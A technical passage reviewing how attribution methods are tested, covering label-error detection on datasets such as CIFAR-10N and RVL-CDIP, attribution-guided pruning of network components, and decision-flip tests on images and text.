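Measured precision depends on who checks the flagged labels. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found signs that some crowd workers had answered carelessly or fraudulently, so they had the flagged reviews checked again under stricter rules. Confirmed mistakes fell from 725 to 541 among the 1,310 IMDB reviews, and from 732 to 510 in a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews. The second check changed the verdict on whether the label was wrong for 434 of the Amazon reviews.

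### Ranking text by loss

Chong and colleagues proposed a simpler detector. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each labelling task and ranked held-out examples by the model's loss. Of the 1,310 IMDB reviews with the highest loss, 68 per cent had wrong labels, compared with 41 per cent of those that confident learning had flagged. On Amazon reviews the figures were 64 and 51 per cent.

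Confident learning had used the predictions of a much simpler text model, so this comparison varies both the method and the model. A fairer comparison is possible on three other datasets, where Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to both a small network and a group of language models. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Ranking | Tweets, 5% wrong | Tweets, 20% wrong | Sentence pairs, 5% wrong |
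|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Small network, confident learning | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Language models, loss | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Language models, confident learning | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Confident learning added almost nothing to either model, so nearly all of the improvement came from the better model. Chong and colleagues did not test an attribution method, but their result is a demanding baseline for one, because an attribution method that uses a strong language model may succeed because of the model's predictions.

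### How human mistakes differ from random flips

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, created CIFAR-10N by asking three crowd workers to label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos. The original labels are treated as correct. Individual workers were wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was wrong for 9 per cent of the photos. A deliberately difficult version, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, has an error rate of 40 per cent, as does CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes and one worker per photo.

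The workers' mistakes clustered among similar classes. They often confused trucks with cars, and in CIFAR-100N they mistook about a fifth of snakes and worms for each other. Mistakes also depended on the particular photo, not just its class. Wei and colleagues divided the photos of each class into five groups of similar images, and the rates of each mistake, such as labelling a deer "horse", differed between groups by far more than chance could explain.

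Some of the mistakes are debatable. Several CIFAR-100 photos show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but the worker answered "man". A detector that doesn't flag "man" as a mistake loses points, even though "man" also describes the photo.

To test whether this pattern matters, Wei and colleagues mislabelled randomly chosen photos, confusing each pair of classes as often as the workers had. When 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, an ordinarily trained network reached about 87 per cent accuracy with the artificial mistakes and 78 per cent with the human ones. The gap was only about one point on CIFAR-100, and one training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with human mistakes. Networks also memorised the workers' wrong labels more easily, which should make those mistakes harder to find, because a memorised label has a low loss.

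Chong and colleagues tested how well ranking by loss finds planted and real labelling mistakes. They took tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech, and made 5 per cent of the labels wrong in several ways. Labels flipped at random or between commonly confused classes had distinctly high losses. Real annotators' mistakes had lower losses, which overlapped much more with those of correct labels. The losses of mistakes that crowd workers confirmed in IMDB reviews overlapped in the same way. Tests on planted errors are therefore likely to overstate how well ranking by loss finds real ones, and the same should hold for attribution scores that depend heavily on the model's error.

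### Attribution methods on annotators' mistakes

*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attribution methods find the mislabelled photos in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Most of the methods estimated how each training photo affected the loss on a separate set of correctly labelled photos, since mislabelled photos should raise that loss. The table shows the methods' AUCs.

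| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst label (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.561 |
| Influence function | 0.597 | 0.658 | 0.575 |
| DataInf | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.537 |
| GEX | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.902 |
| FVM | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.908 |

DataInf is a faster version of influence functions. GEX is another influence estimator, and it needed 32 rounds of extra tuning in this experiment. FVM is Ye and colleagues' own method.

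The first three methods did little better than chance on several of these datasets. Ye and colleagues observed that such estimates become ineffective once a network has converged on training data with wrong labels. They attribute this to the loss on the correctly labelled photos, which curves so sharply near the trained parameters that the usual formula poorly estimates how removing a training photo would change that loss. Applying the influence function to the best checkpoint from earlier in training raised its AUC on the worst-label version from 0.658 to 0.790. Someone cleaning a real dataset could choose the checkpoint this way only if they already knew some of the mistakes.

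TracIn's poor results here are consistent with its success at finding planted errors in 2020, because the tests differed. The 2020 test used self-influence computed from several checkpoints, while this one used influence on other photos, computed from a finished network. The labelling mistakes here were also real rather than planted, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from that change.

FVM first tunes the network on the correctly labelled photos to find parameters where small changes do not raise the loss much. It then scores each training photo by gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the photo's loss and H is the Hessian for the correctly labelled photos. Self-influence has the same form, but its network and Hessian come from different data. On the tuned network, the usual formula for influence on other photos had an AUC of only 0.415 on the worst-label version, so tuning alone does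 not explain FVM's 0.965.

Even so, a network tuned on correct labels will tend to have a high loss on wrong ones, so ranking the photos by that loss alone might also find the mistakes. The comparison included only influence methods, so it doesn't show how much the influence formula adds to this simpler ranking. FVM also needs trusted labels, which a team cleaning a new dataset may not have.

### Rare but correct examples

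Zhu and Cangelosi describe high self-influence as typical of outliers as well as mislabelled examples. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) explains that the other training examples may provide too little information for the model to handle an outlier well, so training on the outlier itself makes a large difference. If the spam filter's data contains a single genuine email in Welsh, the filter may accept that email only because it trained on it.

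Confident learning has a similar weakness. Northcutt and colleagues found that its false alarms included a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and a cockpit view of a runway, correctly labelled as an airliner.

False alarms lower precision more when mistakes are rare. Suppose 300 unusual but correct emails rank alongside the mislabelled ones at the top of a list. If researchers planted 1,000 errors, 77 per cent of the top 1,300 emails are mislabelled. If the dataset contains only 100 real mistakes, 25 per cent of the top 400 are. Planted-error tests often use error rates of 10 per cent or more, so they can hide this problem. False alarms only waste a reviewer's time if the reviewer checks each email, but a program that deletes everything at the top of the list would also remove the rare examples from which the model learns about unusual cases.

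However, rare examples do not always score high. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, planted wrong labels and anomalies in image and tabular datasets. The anomalies included members of a class they had made rare, images from a different dataset and corrupted images. Self-influence was good at finding randomly flipped labels when these made up more than 10 per cent of the data, but neither it nor three other influence-based scores could detect the anomalies.

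Myrtakis and colleagues computed influence using TracIn on the final layer, which may explain part of this. Final-layer TracIn gives a low score to an unusual image that the model classifies confidently, whereas influence functions could score the same image higher because of its leverage. The risk of flagging rare examples therefore differs between attribution methods, even when their scores are all called "self-influence".

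### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of real datasets have relied on people and language models to find mistakes. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) covers datasets in which the label records a writer's stance or sentiment on a topic. It combines manual relabelling with language models as judges and uses no attribution scores. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses an attribution method, but tests it on labels that the researchers flipped on purpose.

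The largest audit covers RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students inspected every document over about two years, and a project lead reviewed all doubtful cases. They found that 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, counting those on documents that fitted no category or more than one. The rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31 per cent for letters. Of the mislabelled letters that they could assign to a better category, 84 per cent were memos.

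Because people had checked every document, Larson and Leach could measure recall without estimating it from a sample. They applied confident learning to the 40,000 test documents, using predictions from eleven models. Between 40 and 57 per cent of the flagged documents had wrong labels, depending on the model and counting labels that the reviewers were unsure about as wrong. The flagged documents included only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of all wrong labels.

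The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, had the highest precision but the lowest recall. In Chong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, language models with a lower loss on the task were better at finding mistakes. The difference probably comes from the kind of mistake. The mistakes in the tweets with 5 per cent wrong labels came from individual annotators who disagreed with the experts. RVL-CDIP's mistakes follow consistent patterns, and Larson and Leach argue that a model trained on them learns the wrong convention and predicts it with high confidence. The tweets with 20 per cent wrong labels fit this explanation. Their mistakes came from majority votes among crowd workers, and the language models outperformed the small network by much less than they did on the other tweets.

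Self-influence should have the same weakness, because it also falls when many similar examples share a wrong label. If many memos in the training data are labelled "letter", they may rank below correctly labelled documents that are hard for the model to classify.

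## Removing parts of a trained network

Pruning gives component attribution scores a practical use, because a pruned network needs less memory and often runs faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed half of the attention heads from BERT, an early language model, which then processed up to 17.5 per cent more examples per second. Pruning is also a convenient way to test the scores, since researchers can remove components from a trained network and immediately measure its accuracy again.

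### Lowest scores first or highest scores first

An engineer who wants a smaller network can remove the lowest-scored components first and see how long the accuracy holds. Removing the highest-scored components first and seeing how quickly accuracy falls suits a researcher who wants to know which parts a task depends on. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) contrasts its aim with that of Michel and colleagues, who removed the least important attention heads to show that many were redundant. The 2023 paper removes the most important heads for each task to study how heads specialise.

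Each removal order mainly tests one end of the ranking. Suppose a network has 100 filters, of which 10 are essential, 40 are useful and 50 do nothing. A method ranks the 10 essential filters first and orders the other 90 at random. Removing filters from the top would make this ranking look perfect at first. Removing 50 from the bottom would take out about 22 useful filters, while a perfect ranking would lose none.

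In *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022) pruned a network that sorts Mars rover photos into five classes. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the 3,894 active neurons in one layer by how much each reduced the loss. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, and held up longest when they removed the lowest-ranked first. Removing neurons at random did much less damage than removing the highest-ranked ones. A network with many spare neurons can stay accurate for a while under almost any pruning, so its accuracy after pruning supports a ranking only if random pruning lowers accuracy more.

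### Scoring attention heads by gradient

Michel and colleagues imagined a switch ξₕ on the output of each attention head h, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A head's score is the average sensitivity of the loss to its switch:

Iₕ = the average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ|

Here L(x) is the model's loss on input x. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so one forward and one backward pass per input are enough to score all the heads. The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If the derivative is 0.2 on one input and −0.2 on another, the head scores 0.2, but a plain average would give it zero.

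They first switched off heads one at a time in a model that translates English into French. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only eight made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when switched off, and in four of those cases quality improved. They then removed heads from the whole model in order of Iₕ, lowest first. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads without noticeable harm, and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could lose about 40 per cent. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. Many heads could therefore be removed individually but not all together.

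Ranking heads by Iₕ gave better results than ranking them by how much performance changed when each was switched off alone. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar result for a score that adds up gradients as a head's attention increases from zero. Pruning by this score worked much better than pruning by single-head accuracy differences, and about as well as pruning by a gradient score like Iₕ. One likely reason is that removing one head changes accuracy so little that chance largely determines the ranking.

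### When two components do the same job

To compare how different scores handle the earlier example of two filters that do the same work, suppose filters A and B can each produce an output of 1 on their own, and the output is 0 only if both are missing. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a single-ablation score of 0, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

The gradients for these parts are also zero in the intact network. If the output is min(1, ξ_A + ξ_B) and both switches are on, they add up to 2, so turning either down slightly leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged.

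Shapley values average a component's contribution over all orders in which the components could be added to an empty network. If either of two components, A and B, can raise the output from 0 to 1 alone, and the other then adds nothing, A contributes 1 when added first and 0 when added second. Its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and B's is the same. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5 to each if both are scaled up together from 0 to 1, because the output rises until they reach 0.5 and then stays flat.

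The Shapley values indicate that the engineer shouldn't remove both A and B, but they don't show that removing only one leaves the output unchanged. This matters if the network also contains a component C that independently adds 0.3 to the output, for a full output of 1.3. The single-ablation scores of A, B and C are then 0, 0 and 0.3, while their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Ranking | Output after removing one component | Output after removing two |
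|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 1.3 (without A) | 0.3 (without A and B) |
| Shapley value | 1.0 (without C) | 1.0 (without C and A) |
| Single ablation, rescored after each removal | 1.3 (without A) | 1.0 (without A and C) |

Single ablation works better when the engineer removes one component, but Shapley values work better when the engineer removes two. Rescoring after each removal does best in both cases, because B's score rises from 0 to 1 once A is removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) rescores attention heads at each step because removing heads changes the gradients and internal representations. Rescoring takes more computation, and many methods skip it.

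If a network still performs well after pruning, the remaining components are sufficient for the inputs in the test. The removed components may nevertheless have contributed to the original network. In the example, A and B do exactly the same thing, so the engineer can remove whichever comes first in the list.

Single-ablation scores can also mislead when components interact in other ways. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how removing neurons changed a small language model's loss on its written reasoning. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a fall in loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 90 per cent of cases. Most of the individual effects were also smaller than the measurement's rounding error. Rankings from two halves of the data agreed well only when he scored about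 100 neurons together (rank correlation 0.78, compared with 0.06 for single neurons).

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to the filters of image classifiers. The value of filter i is

φᵢ = the average over all orders of V(S and i) − V(S)

where S is the set of filters that come before i in an order, and V is the network's performance when only the filters in brackets work. They replaced the output of every other filter with its average over a set of images.

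Inception-v3, one of the networks Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters, so they could not try every order of removing them. They sampled random orders and stopped following an order once so many filters were missing that the network no longer worked. They also used most of the computation on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. On a smaller network, focusing on these uncertain filters reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the final ranking was almost the same.

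Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet photos from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to neurons, twice as many had to be removed to do similar damage.

Many of the top filters were in the network's early layers, which detect general properties such as colour and texture. Every later layer depends on these, so a large drop in accuracy shows that the network needs a filter but reveals little about what the filter does. In a second, more specific experiment, Ghorbani and Zou scored filters for a single class, such as zebras, and left out those that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced how well the network recognised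 that class, while its overall accuracy stayed the same. For the class "carousel", accuracy fell to 8 per cent after removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value, compared with 40 per cent after removing the top 20 by conductance.

They also tested how redundancy changes the results by training a network with dropout, which randomly switches off filters during training and so encourages redundancy among them. More of this network's Shapley values were close to zero, and it could lose almost half of its filters, lowest values first, with little harm to its performance. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values still ruined its performance.

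The same scores can help repair a network. One network that guessed gender from photos was right for 54.7 per cent of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative scores for accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised this to 81.9 per cent. The increase shows that removing the filters helped on those photos, whether or not the scores correctly divide responsibility among all the filters.

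### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Shapley values require many runs of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one forward and one backward pass per input. It starts with a score at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used a version that follows only positive contributions:

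Rᵢ = the sum over neurons j in the next layer of Rⱼ × (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / (the sum over neurons k of (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺)

Here R is a neuron's relevance, a is its activity, w is the weight of a connection, and ⁺ means that negative values count as zero. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 might receive contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three neurons. The first gets three quarters of the relevance, or 0.6, the second gets 0.2 and the third gets nothing. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and a filter's score is the sum of its neurons' relevance.

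Yeom and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and pruned them, without retraining them, for a task with only three of those classes. They computed the scores from 10 images per class. At some pruning levels, pruning by relevance gave higher accuracy than pruning by a gradient score of the same type as Iₕ. The difference was up to 61.8 percentage points on ResNet-18 and up to 9.6 points on VGG-16, an older image classifier.

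They also experimented on small artificial datasets, removing 1,000 of a network's 3,000 hidden neurons, chosen either by relevance or by the size of their weights. Both methods preserved the network's decisions well, but at most 10 per cent of the first 250 neurons each would remove were the same. Very different sets of neurons can be dispensable, so passing the test does not identify the unimportant ones.

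Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, tuned the relevance rules to keep accuracy as high as possible during pruning. The table gives the largest percentage of components they could remove while keeping 95 per cent of the original accuracy, again on three classes and without retraining. The figures are accurate to about three percentage points.

| Ranking | ResNet-50, filters | Vision transformer, neurons | Vision transformer, heads |
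|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, tuned for pruning | 45 | 57 | 66 |
| Relevance, rules known for faithful heatmaps | 45 | 51 | 51 |
| Relevance, rules of Yeom and colleagues | 27 | 48 | 44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 15 | 33 | 39 |
| Random | 5 | 26 | 47 |

All the attribution methods easily beat random pruning on ResNet-50. On the vision transformer's attention heads, Integrated Gradients did worse than random pruning, and the original relevance rules did no better. Without the comparison to random pruning, Integrated Gradients might have seemed successful, because the network still worked after losing 39 per cent of its heads.

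The best rules for explaining an image were not always the best for pruning. Hatefi and colleagues could remove 64 per cent of the heads using a simple relevance rule that tends to produce noisy heatmaps, 13 percentage points more than with the rules known for faithful heatmaps. They suggest that adding up the scores within each component reduces the noise. They also found it best to start by removing components with scores near zero rather than those with the most negative scores. A component with a negative score counts against the predicted class, so removing it also changes the output.

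*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extended relevance-based pruning to language models. In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) scored each neuron in the language model T5 by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. They then repeated the calculation with randomly chosen words in place of the answer. The correct answers usually led to better pruning, but on some tasks the random words worked about as well, so good pruning on those tasks did not depend on finding the neurons responsible for the answer.

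### Retraining can hide a poor choice

Engineers often fine-tune a pruned network, meaning they train it a little further. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical way to restore a pruned language model. Fine-tuning makes sense in practice, but it weakens pruning as a test of attribution methods, because the remaining components can learn to do the work of the missing ones.

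Lundstrom and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the neurons in three layers of their rover network, which reduced its accuracy on the training photos from 91.6 to 56.7 per cent. Retraining raised accuracy to 88.9 per cent with the same neurons still missing. When they removed only half of the neurons, accuracy was 79.3 per cent before retraining and 90.0 per cent after it. Retraining reduced the difference between the two from 22.6 points to 1.1, and it could similarly shrink the difference between a good and a bad ranking of neurons.

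*Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) reports a related experiment on a model that summarises dialogues. Removing the highest-ranked heads from the finished model lowered its main score by 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the lowest-ranked heads. The researchers also switched heads off during fine-tuning, and suggest that the model learned to use the remaining heads instead.

When Yeom and colleagues retrained their networks after each round of pruning, the choice of ranking often mattered little. After they removed 30 per cent of the filters from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, four rankings gave accuracies between 93.0 and 93.4 per cent. The gap was larger for ResNet-50 on photos of scenes. After they removed 55 per cent of its filters, accuracy was 85.4 per cent with the relevance ranking and 80.3 per cent with the gradient ranking. However, the network pruned by relevance needed 3.0 billion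 operations per image, compared with 2.45 billion for the network pruned by gradient. Removing equal numbers of filters doesn't produce networks of equal size, and the extra capacity may explain part of the advantage.

Two studies of pruning in general raise a stronger doubt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, started from random weights and trained networks of the same shape as ones that had been pruned by removing whole filters or similar structures. These did as well as the pruned and fine-tuned networks, or better, so the weights that pruning had preserved gave no advantage in final accuracy. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, examined methods that choose, before training, which connections to keep. They shuffled the kept connections within each layer without changing their number, and the trained networks performed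 just as well.

Neither study tested attribution scores, but both show that final accuracy may depend on how much pruning removes from each layer, but little on which components it removes. To test the scores, researchers should measure accuracy before retraining. They should also compare pruning by each ranking with random pruning that removes the same number of components from each layer.

### The value that replaces a component

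Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resampled ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input. The choice of replacement can change the rankings.

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and answers an input correctly only if each component's signal stays on the same side of a threshold as before the ablation. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the network loses from ablating each component alone.

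| Component | Normal signal | Threshold | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 on 90% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| C | 1 on 50% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Component A is the most important under zero ablation, B under mean ablation and C under resampled ablation. A has the same output for every input, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. B's mean is 0.9, a value the network never receives in normal use. This is below the threshold, so the network gets 90 per cent of inputs wrong. With resampling, B's signal is wrong only when the original and replacement values differ, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time.

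The right way to ablate a component depends on the purpose. Deleting a component usually has the same effect as zero ablation. If an engineer deletes it and adds its mean output back as a constant, mean ablation predicts the damage. Resampling measures how much the component's response to the specific input matters, and it uses only values that the component produces. But it can combine signals from different inputs in ways that never occur in normal use.

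Michel and colleagues replaced heads with zeros, while Ghorbani and Zou used means to preserve the average signal to later layers. Mishra scored heads with mean ablation but pruned them by setting their weights to zero. He therefore did not measure exactly the effect of pruning, although the mismatch was the same for all the scores he compared.

### The output that the scores describe

A component's score also depends on the output used to compute it. Mishra compared two scores for heads in language models that write out their reasoning before answering a school mathematics problem. One score measured how much removing a head raised the loss on the final answer, and the other the effect on the reasoning text.

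In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, scoring heads by the loss on the final answer gave much worse results than scoring them by the loss on the reasoning. The model has usually stated its answer in the reasoning and only needs to copy it, so most heads have little effect on the loss on the answer. In one of the models, a single head out of 336 received 97 per cent of the total score, and the order of the rest was nearly arbitrary. Pruning 40 heads by this ranking gave an accuracy 27.6 points lower than pruning by the reasoning scores (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 37.3). The gap was 32.2 points in the other model. In two larger models, the results varied too much between repetitions to show which method was better.

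Pruning by weight size, a non-attribution baseline, cut the first model's accuracy from 63 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Pruning by the reasoning scores kept about half of the original accuracy, so those scores captured something that weight size did not. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related score, the increase in task loss from masking one head at a time. Mishra checked that this method does not use the final-answer score that failed in his experiment.

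### Subnetworks of many sizes

Researchers also remove components to find a circuit, a small part of a network that can do a particular task by itself. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) grades attribution methods on this. It keeps the components or connections with the highest scores and replaces the activity of the rest, usually with activity from a similar input that calls for a different answer. It then measures

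faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is performance on the task, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full network.

A method might do well with 10 per cent of the connections and badly with 1 per cent, so the benchmark repeats the measurement at many circuit sizes and reports two summaries. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger for circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full network. The two can disagree because a circuit may outperform the full network if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

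Suppose one method's faithfulness is 0, 1.2 and 1 when the circuit contains none, half and all of the connections, and another method's is 0, 1 and 1. If we join the points with straight lines, the first method has the larger area under the curve, 0.85 compared with 0.75, so it is better at finding a subnetwork that does the task. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0 for the first method and 1, 0 and 0 for the second. If we ignore the small region where the first method's line crosses 1, these distances give areas of about 0.35 and 0.25. The second method's area is smaller, so it is better at finding a subnetwork that matches the model.

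Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested several language models on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The best performers were attribution methods and methods that learn directly which connections to keep. The fastest attribution methods use gradients to approximate the effect of replacing each part, so they can miss parts that work together. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that such a method dropped cooperating attention heads from small circuits. They used it only to narrow down the candidates, then learned which connections to keep. This preserved the cooperating heads and was 46 per cent faster than their baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness.

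### Removing heads linked to bias

Some researchers try to make language models fairer by finding attention heads that seem to cause bias and switching them off. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tests one such method, which asks a model to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Picking a group counts as unfair, and declining to choose counts as fair. The method scores every head on both kinds of answer, then calls for switching off the heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

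Alam applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the 10 prescribed heads in each. For comparison, he used ten random sets of 10 heads from the same layers. The table shows the proportion of unfair answers to 80 new questions, excluding answers he could not classify.

| Heads switched off | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.708 |
| Prescribed | 0.775 | 0.795 |
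| Random, lowest and highest | 0.641 to 1.000 | 0.603 to 0.886 |

Removing the prescribed heads did not make either model fairer, and the results fall well inside the range for random selections. That range excludes three random selections that damaged the models' answers too much. It is so wide that a comparison with only one random selection could have led to almost any conclusion, depending on the selection. Removing Qwen's prescribed heads would have appeared to reduce bias compared with a random result of 1.000, but to increase it compared with 0.641.

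Alam also reversed the selection and switched off 10 heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 fair answers into unfair ones on Qwen and 13 on Llama, and none changed the other way. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of removing heads. However, Qwen's proportion of unfair answers was still within the range for random removal, so only the Llama result clearly stands out.

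The original description of the method leaves some details open, so Alam also tried a second version of the score, which selected mostly different heads. With this version, switching off the prescribed heads made Qwen less fair. Llama's proportion of unfair answers fell to 0.582, but 25 of its 80 answers could no longer be classified. Counting those 25 as "not unfair" would have lowered the proportion to 0.40 and made the damage to the model look like a larger improvement in fairness.

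## Changing the input until the prediction flips

Feature attribution methods score the parts of one input, so researchers can test them by changing the highest-scored parts and running the model again. If the scores are right, a few changes should cause a decision flip, a change in the predicted class. In the spam filter example, deleting the word "prize" might move an email from "spam" to "not spam". The test needs no correct labels, and its basic form needs no retraining, unlike a search for training examples whose removal flips a prediction.

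### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits from MNIST in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They gave white pixels a value of −1 and black pixels a value of 1, so they could flip a pixel's colour by multiplying its value by −1. The paper also introduced LRP, which later researchers adapted for pruning.

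Flipping the highest-scored pixels first quickly lowered the network's score for the correct digit, and eventually another digit scored higher. Starting with pixels whose scores were close to zero lowered the correct digit's score much more slowly.

Some of the highest-scored pixels were blank. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, and filling in the highest-scored blank pixels turned a 3 into an 8. Someone who expected a good method to highlight only the digit's strokes would have counted those scores as mistakes.

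Flipping suits digits because almost every pixel is either black or white. Photos have no such opposite, and Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photos by filling squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours. They changed 100 squares in each photo, or 15.7 per cent of its area, starting with the most relevant. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

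AOPC = the average over photos of [1/(L + 1)] × the sum over k from 0 to L of (f(x₀) − f(xₖ))

Here f is the network's score for the class it originally predicted, x₀ is the original photo, xₖ is the photo after k changes, and L is the total number of changes. A ranking gets a high AOPC if the score drops early. AOPC also counts changes in the score that are too small to flip the prediction.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 photos from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, although the test doesn't rely on LRP's rules. For the same network, ranking by gradient size did worse than a random order on one collection but better, at least for the first changes, on the collection that supplied the network's training photos. An attribution method's result can therefore depend on how similar the test photos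 are to the model's training photos.

### Attention weights and decision flips

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used decision flips to examine a dispute about how to interpret attention in text models. Many text models contain an attention layer, which combines the internal representations of words or sentences using weights that add up to 1. People often take a high weight to mean that the decision depended on that word or sentence.

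Serrano and Smith studied models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did not delete any words from the text, so their results concern the attention layer's inputs, which earlier layers had already processed.

One experiment on models with attention over sentences removed either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. For 84 to 90 per cent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the prediction, although these models usually combined ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is that several sentences may each reveal the topic, for example in a question about sport.

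They then removed items from the top of the ranking until the prediction flipped. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with rankings by gradient and by gradient times attention weight. Ideally, they would have compared the removed items with the smallest set that could flip the prediction, but finding that set would mean trying every combination, and a text with 30 sentences has more than a billion.

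Ordering removals by attention weight often flipped the prediction sooner than a random order, but ordering them by gradient usually did better still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder (a stage that mixes information from neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer), the gradient order flipped the prediction first for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Whenever the gradient order needs fewer removals, the attention order has missed a smaller set that flips the prediction, though the gradient order may not have found the smallest one.

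Flips often came very late, and for some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their original class until nearly everything had been removed. This seems to be largely because encoders that read the whole text can spread information from a few telling words across the representations of many others. Flips came much sooner in models whose encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours. In models without an encoder, flips came sooner still, and attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. The number of removals before a flip therefore depends on how the model stores information as well as on how good the ranking is.

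### Four measures for text

Later studies usually delete words from the text itself. The table defines four common measures.

| Measure | What researchers calculate | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Top-word flip rate | Share of predictions that change after deleting the highest-scored word | Higher |
| Fraction removed before a flip | Share of the words deleted, highest-scored first, when the prediction first changes (1 if it never does) | Lower |
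| Comprehensiveness | Average fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highest-scored words | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Average fall in that probability after keeping only the highest-scored words | Lower |

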